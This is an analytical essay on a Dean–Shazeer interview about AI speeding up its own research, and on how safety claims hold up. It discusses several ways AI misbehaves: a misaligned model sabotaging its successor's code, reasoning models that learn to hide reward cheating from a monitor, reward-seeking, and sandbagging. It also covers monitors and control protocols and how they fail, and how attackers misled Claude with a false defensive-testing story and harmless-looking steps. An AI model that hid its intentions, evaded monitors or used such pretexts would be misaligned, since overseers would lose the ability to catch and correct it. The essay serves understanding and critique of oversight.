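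Other specialists disputed this. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that older optimisation software often did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in 2024 that the group had not first trained the method on earlier chips and had used far less computation. *Nature* reviewed the original paper and let it stand, with an addendum. Google's use of AlphaChip for several generations of TPU is good evidence that the layouts work, but weaker evidence that they beat the best alternative, because outsiders can't try rival software on Google's confidential designs. Floorplanning is also only one step in those 12 to 18 months.

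AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, three months after the interview, is closer to the loop that Patel described. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. It simplified an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming TPU and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also made a matrix multiplication routine in Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's own training time by 1%. Amdahl's law again limited the overall gain, since the routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

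### "Quite possibly"

Patel asked whether this could lead to an explosion of capabilities, with AI improving faster and faster as it passed human intelligence. "Quite possibly," said Shazeer. Dean said "Yeah", then said he hoped models would solve much longer problems reliably. That is relevant because a model that gets lost after ten steps can't run a research project, but it doesn't answer Patel's question about what happens once models can run one.

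Patel later returned to the question, contrasting gradual AI improvement over two decades with a world in which the two years between Gemini 4 and Gemini 5 are the most important in human history. Shazeer said he expected a lot of acceleration, and that he had stopped cleaning his garage because he was waiting for the robots. Dean didn't choose between the two scenarios, but expected each of the next few generations to be substantially better than the last.

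They also had different pictures of who would do the research. When they discussed Dean's modular model, Shazeer said they would need "a million automated researchers to invent all of this stuff". Dean said that would be great, but he described human researchers "just gently steering a more automated search process". He thought this might go 100 times faster than managing every experiment by hand.

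At the price Shazeer gave for tokens, each of his million researchers would cost about $4.30 a day if they wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock. All of them together would cost about $1.6 billion a year. Their experiments would cost far more. If each researcher ran a single test at a thousandth of full scale, together they would use as much computation as 1,000 full-sized runs. Dean wanted people to decide which discoveries go into the model, partly as a safeguard, so his version would run short of human attention first. A search that goes 100 times faster would give those people 100 times as many results to judge.

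### Junior engineers and half-day tasks

At the time of the interview, AI helped with research at Google mostly by writing code. Dean cited a figure from Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI generated 25% of the characters going into the company's code, with human oversight. In May 2025, according to Sequoia, Dean predicted that AI systems would reach the level of junior engineers within a year.

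Dean's forecast held up better on METR's tests than in real work. METR measured a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, which many junior engineers couldn't match. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed, unaided, the research tasks its staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 23% in March 2026, probably too low to be acceptable from a junior engineer. It had risen to 46% by October, so Dean's forecast looks somewhat early for this kind of work.

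The improvement from 23% to 46% can more than quadruple the time an agent saves. Suppose a researcher would need three hours for a task, takes half an hour to check the agent's attempt, and does the whole task personally if the agent failed. The agent then saves the researcher an average of 11 minutes per task at 23% success and 53 minutes at 46%. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI had already announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

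### Is progress any faster?

OpenAI's success rates measure how much work its agents can do but not how fast its models improve, because researchers could hand half their tasks to agents and still wait just as long for the full-sized runs.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If AI accounted for all of it, and full-sized runs take 30% of the cycle, the rest of Anthropic's research must be going about 3.5 times faster. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

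Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). By then AI wrote most of its production code, up from the quarter Dean had mentioned, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

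A few weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a rather different impression, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The term covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it for the faster launches, and that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. He said on DeepMind's own podcast that AI agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini (*Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, Faisal, 2026). But he thought full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

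The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Google's four models are variants of one generation that make different trade-offs between speed and depth, so their release within five weeks is weak evidence of how quickly the best model improves. AI can also contribute a great deal without the index rising any faster than before. If improvements get harder to find, as they did with chips, progress would slow without extra help, and AI may be providing enough help to keep it steady. Kavukcuoglu, an executive talking to the *Financial Times*, also had an interest in making his lab sound fast.

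The gap between Google and Anthropic is harder to explain. Anthropic may have automated more of its research. Also, METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, on which models have been improving fastest, whereas Google's index may give more weight to other abilities. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, expected "clear gains" in the speed of research and said all the leading labs were focused on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The labs may also have reached those gains at different times.

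### Discovery Loop

Dean's new company is trying to turn the loop into a business. It aims first to accelerate machine learning research and only eventually to automate it, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Dean's co-founders are Quoc Le, Oriol Vinyals and Sanjay Ghemawat, his co-creator on MapReduce.

The plan on Discovery Loop's website closely resembles the cycle Dean described to Patel, but leaves less for people to do. Researchers propose an experiment, run it, examine the results and try again, mostly one step after another. The company wants its systems to do all of this and to run thousands of experiments in parallel. It will begin with machine learning, using what it finds to improve its own technology, and then move on to problems such as better medicines and cheaper solar energy. It believes the approach can solve "any learning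 loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering. Machine learning is the easy case because a small experiment produces a score within hours, while testing a medicine takes years.

*Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that the company has a founding team of 43 and has raised $1.2 billion, some of it from Google's parent company, Alphabet. The team first built its own file system, scheduler and coding tools to control how agents write code changes and when experiments run. It has since run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, but Dean doesn't say how many improved anything. If each loop tested one idea at the odds Shazeer gave, about 100 would have worked and 50 would have combined with the rest.

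Dean also writes that "based on various metrics" the team is at least ten times as productive per person as what its members have seen elsewhere. When Patel asked in the interview whether he expected AI to make him 10 or 100 times as productive, Dean answered with the example of a model that wrote a simple database from a paragraph of instructions. The new claim is much bolder, but he doesn't name the metrics. People can misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so a real gain is likely. But a new company with a hand-picked team and no old products to maintain would probably get more done per person than Google even without AI.

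At the hourly price of $3.60 per chip implied by Shazeer's figures, Discovery Loop could rent about 38,000 chips for a year with $1.2 billion if it spent nothing on salaries. That would pay for many small experiments but probably not many attempts at a model the size of Gemini, so the company may struggle to find out which of its discoveries still work at full scale.

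## What they said about safety and misuse

In the chapter of the interview called "Fast takeoff and superalignment", Patel asked what happens if something goes wrong inside the research feedback loop. He first described an ordinary failure, in which Google botches the last stage of Gemini 3's training and the model might spread misinformation. That would be a bad mistake, but Google could redo the training. A misaligned model inside the loop, however, might write code that serves its own objective, and a couple of years later the loop might produce millions of copies of a programmer as good as Dean, all with the wrong goals. Patel thought "a million evil Jeff Deans" could be worse than any other risk except perhaps nuclear war, and Dean responded by asking where they would get the training data.

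For this to happen, a model has to acquire a goal that its developers didn't intend, hide it while working on its successor, and pass it on, all before people can notice. Patel only asked his guests to treat the outcome as plausible, and didn't argue for each step.

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of very capable AI, agrees that it is plausible but doesn't expect it by default. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that reinforcement learning at the time used tasks that took at most a week, so he would expect models to learn to pursue short-term rewards rather than goals that take years. He also thinks an intelligence explosion would take years rather than months after the first automated researchers.

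Shah is less reassuring about the mistakes Patel called fixable. Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can break something unrelated, so Google mostly responds to problems by using filters outside the model. He also told Wiblin that capabilities grow fairly smoothly, while a model's tendency to do bad things can change a lot between versions, because small changes in the last stage of training can have large effects. If so, Gemini 3's good behaviour is only weak evidence that Gemini 4 will behave well.

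### Between two extremes

Shazeer first replied that developers have to be more careful as systems get more powerful. Dean put himself "somewhere in the middle", between people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. He said both groups treat the outcome as something that just happens, whereas he wants to steer it towards uses such as education and health care and away from computers with unlimited control.

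Dean cited a paper he had co-written, "Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" (2024). It places its nine authors between slightly different extremes, a laissez-faire attitude and government overregulation, and proposes 18 milestones for research that serves the common good. The paper addresses how much to regulate and what to build, whereas Patel was asking whether the builders would stay in control. Dean's middle position on regulation is compatible with any answer to that question.

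Dean also told Patel that Google had a really good view of how to approach these issues, and called its AI principles "a pretty nice framework" for weighing the trade-offs. Google rewrote those principles on 4 February 2025, eight days before the interview came out. It dropped its 2018 list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The new text calls for human oversight and for benefits that substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Neither version contains a test for a model that does AI research, but outsiders could at least check Google's conduct against the old list.

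### Models that check models

Shazeer said analysing text seems to be easier than generating it, so language models can read other models' output and flag anything problematic or dangerous. He believes this "will actually be the solution to a lot of these control issues."

He is probably right about honest mistakes. Running a test on a program is easier than writing the program, and a reader often spots an error that the writer missed. Deliberate sabotage is harder to catch, because the checker has to search every good hiding place to find the one the saboteur used.

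Researchers at OpenAI tried a version of Shazeer's idea in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). They used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the model's written reasoning. So a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, at least when the stronger one writes out its reasoning.

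They then penalised the model during training whenever the checker flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) found a related problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and taught each that its grader would reward one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the rewarded behaviour more often. That fits Shah's prediction that models learn to grab rewards, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to use a checking model as the grader. Using a checker to detect cheating seems safer than using it to train the model.

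Patel raised a different objection, that AI would eventually write and train the checkers too, so a misaligned model could weaken the program meant to catch it. One remedy is to keep a checker from before the loop started. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, distinguishes between trusted models, probably too weak to plot against people, and untrusted ones, capable enough to be dangerous. A trusted model scores how suspicious an untrusted model's work looks, and people examine the work with the highest scores. Shah told Wiblin that this framework had influenced him a lot, and that Google will probably rely on such arguments in the medium term to show that Gemini is safe to use internally.

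A fixed checker falls further behind with every generation of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how much that matters in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had models play games in which one side tries to get something past an overseer, and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. They estimated that oversight of a system 400 points above the original overseer, even with a chain of intermediate models to help, would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game and 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a backdoor in code. The backdoor game is closer to Patel's scenario.

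Checkers may also be biased. Epoch AI tested six models on its own office work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A checker with that bias would tend to approve what a similar model had written.

Still, a checker doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it catches 99% of sabotaged changes and a misaligned model submits 100 of them. The chance that at least one gets through is

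1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

But if the lab stops everything at the first real alarm, the model has only a 1% chance of getting any sabotage through before someone catches it. Recognising the real alarm is hard. If the same checker wrongly flags 1% of honest changes, then 100,000 honest changes and ten sabotaged ones will set off about 1,010 alarms, and somebody has to go through them to find the ten real ones.

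### The person who says yes

In the chapter "A million evil Jeff Deans", Patel asked what they would want to know for sure before letting Gemini 4 help with AI research. Dean said a human would still be in charge. The system would explore ideas and return results, and people would decide whether a new learning algorithm went into the core code base. Google could then benefit from a partly self-improving system without letting it go "full-on self-improving" with nobody looking.

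A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Turing Award winners, had already proposed much the same rule in March 2024. They called for a red line against any AI system copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They didn't define approval, so an engineer who clicked "accept" without much thought might technically meet the requirement.

Most ideas fail, so people would need to review only a small share of them. If Google tests 100,000 ideas and 2% work, as Shazeer suggested, people have 2,000 changes to consider. At half an hour each, that takes 1,000 hours, or 25 people for a week, which Google can manage. A hundred such batches a week would require 2,500 people, and long before that point somebody will suggest having a model review the changes first.

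I worry more about the reviewer's judgement than about the count, because they can read a change in half an hour but may not have time to understand it.

Earlier in the interview, in "Debugging at scale", Shazeer told Patel that bugs in training code usually have no effect, sometimes make a model slightly worse and sometimes make it better. When the effect is slight, nobody knows the bug is there. Dean added that neural networks tolerate noise so well that they work around things engineers have set up wrongly. He joked about an "adversarial machine" that quietly corrupts one bit in every calculation. Deliberate errors can also stay hidden from the people who built the system.

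Approval at this point also covers only what goes into the next model, not what agents do while they run the experiments. By November 2026, Google's agents were already spending part of the lab's computing budget themselves.

### Aircraft and neurons

Dean called safety an engineering problem and compared it to aircraft software, which has a good record at a risky task. Patel replied that nobody leaves a 737 in a box with a lot of computers for a couple of years and gets back version 1000.

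That objection is fair, and the comparison with aviation has problems even without a feedback loop. Aviation regulators want a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For the most critical software, engineers trace the code back to written requirements and test each condition in it. Nobody can do this with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from billions of weights that no engineer wrote. The standard would also have to be higher, because a million copies of a model running around the clock would reach a billion hours in 42 days.

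Dean didn't seem to want that kind of understanding. In "Getting back to modularity", he praised work at Anthropic by his former intern Chris Olah and others, who used a sparse autoencoder to look inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few recognisable features from a very long list. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Dean called it a neuron, but such a feature is usually a pattern spread over many neurons. But he then told Patel it was unclear whether anyone needs this. As long as the overall output is good, "we don't necessarily care what every neuron in the Gemini model is doing."

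That is sensible for translation or spelling correction. But in Patel's scenario, a misaligned model produces good output until it has a reason not to, so good output can't show that the model is aligned. Google does look for this possibility, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them.

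The safety case is the part of aviation practice that transfers best. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review* describes how six outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case using methods from other safety-critical industries. They looked for any credible doubt that could change its conclusion. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with the company. That is slow compared with AI development, given that Google released four variants of Gemini 4 in five weeks.

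### Misuse, and who gets access

Dean named two misuses, misinformation and automated hacking. In November 2025, after the interview, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company, and split the work into steps that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

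Finding software vulnerabilities has become easier too. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that people had recorded more than 100,000 that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled as well. But defenders can use the same AI models to find and fix flaws.

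Dean suggested limiting misuse by offering a model only through an interface. The weights stay on the company's machines, so the company can monitor use, filter requests and close accounts. In the Claude case, Anthropic could detect the campaign and ban the accounts because the attackers had to use its servers, but by then they had already breached at least one target.

A company can also give defenders a head start by limiting early access to a model. Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon, which can find and repair security holes on its own, only to security experts and selected partners, according to גינזבורג (2026), in *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, on the Israeli news site ynet.

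None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't see what people do with it or close their accounts, and users can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Google releases such models under the name Gemma. An interface also doesn't help in Patel's scenario, where the dangerous model is operating inside the company. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had reached real systems during testing in several cases, before any customer was involved.

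Shazeer told Patel that the goal is to empower people, so he wanted few restrictions, "closing off as few parts of the space as we can." But he and Dean were both against letting somebody create a million evil software engineers. Shazeer said this doesn't empower people, because it will hurt others.

He also made a commercial argument. Safety often limits what a company can deploy, so a company has to be very good at it to sell its products. This gives Google a reason to stop Gemini from insulting customers or helping hackers, but that reason is weaker when a competitor is about to release something. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, six weeks after the interview came out, without the safety information it had promised to publish. Sixty British lawmakers later accused it of breaking its commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of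 trust* (2025). The argument also hardly applies to a model that a company uses only for its own research, since no customer will see it.

### The test for Gemini 4

Patel asked for a test, but Dean's answer about human oversight described a procedure, and neither guest named a test. They also didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Google had published it seven months before the recording, and it already covered models that speed up AI research. Its first version gave a tripling in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of such a speedup.

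Google revised the framework on the same day as its AI principles. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended particularly high security for models that can do machine learning research. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added protocols for models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The version of April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has three thresholds that bear on Patel's question:

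| Threshold | A model reaches it when | What Google does or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness | Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control, absent further safeguards | Periodic reviews of the risk, including risky internal uses |
| Research acceleration | Google has used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Security level 3 |
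| Research automation | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security level 4 |

The security levels follow a five-step scale from the research institute RAND and protect mainly against theft of the weights. For either research threshold, Google also requires a safety case before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. Letting a model write its successor's training code would presumably count as high-risk.

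This is a much better answer than Patel got, but it has gaps. A model reaches the acceleration threshold only once it "has been used" to speed up progress, so the loop is already running faster by the time the threshold applies, though Google sets earlier alert thresholds that should give some warning. "Substantially" is also vaguer than the original tripling. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which would have fallen short of the old example, and it's unclear whether it would count now. The requirement for a safety case doesn't cover further development of the model, and Google itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

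Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* assessed the risks of AI research for the previous generation. Google did the same for Gemini 4 Argon and found no significant speed-up. So Gemini 4 was tested in a sense, but it was already helping with the research by then, and the test measured how much it helped more directly than whether anyone should trust it. A separate part of the report covers loss of control, including whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions.

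Google published a fuller plan in April 2025, two months after the interview. The paper, which Shah co-wrote, proposes using AI to help judge models' work during training, then monitoring the models in case that training failed. Dean and Shazeer had described parts of this approach to Patel, but not the assumption that training might fail. In *On Google's Safety Plan* (thezvi), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company for writing down and sharing its plan, regardless of the plan's quality.

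Dean's own company, Discovery Loop, has published much less. Its website described no safeguards in August 2026, and Dean mentioned none in the announcement excerpted in *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop* (Jacobs and Dean). He did say that the company is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests but doesn't require any particular safety measure. FutureSearch (2026) couldn't identify any safety or policy staff there in mid-October.

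A two-month-old company may well have had unpublished rules, and a small team can watch its experiments closely. But it has no customers to impose the commercial discipline Shazeer described, and it is automating work that Dean told Patel a person would stay in charge of. Dean hasn't said publicly which decisions his new systems must still refer to a human.
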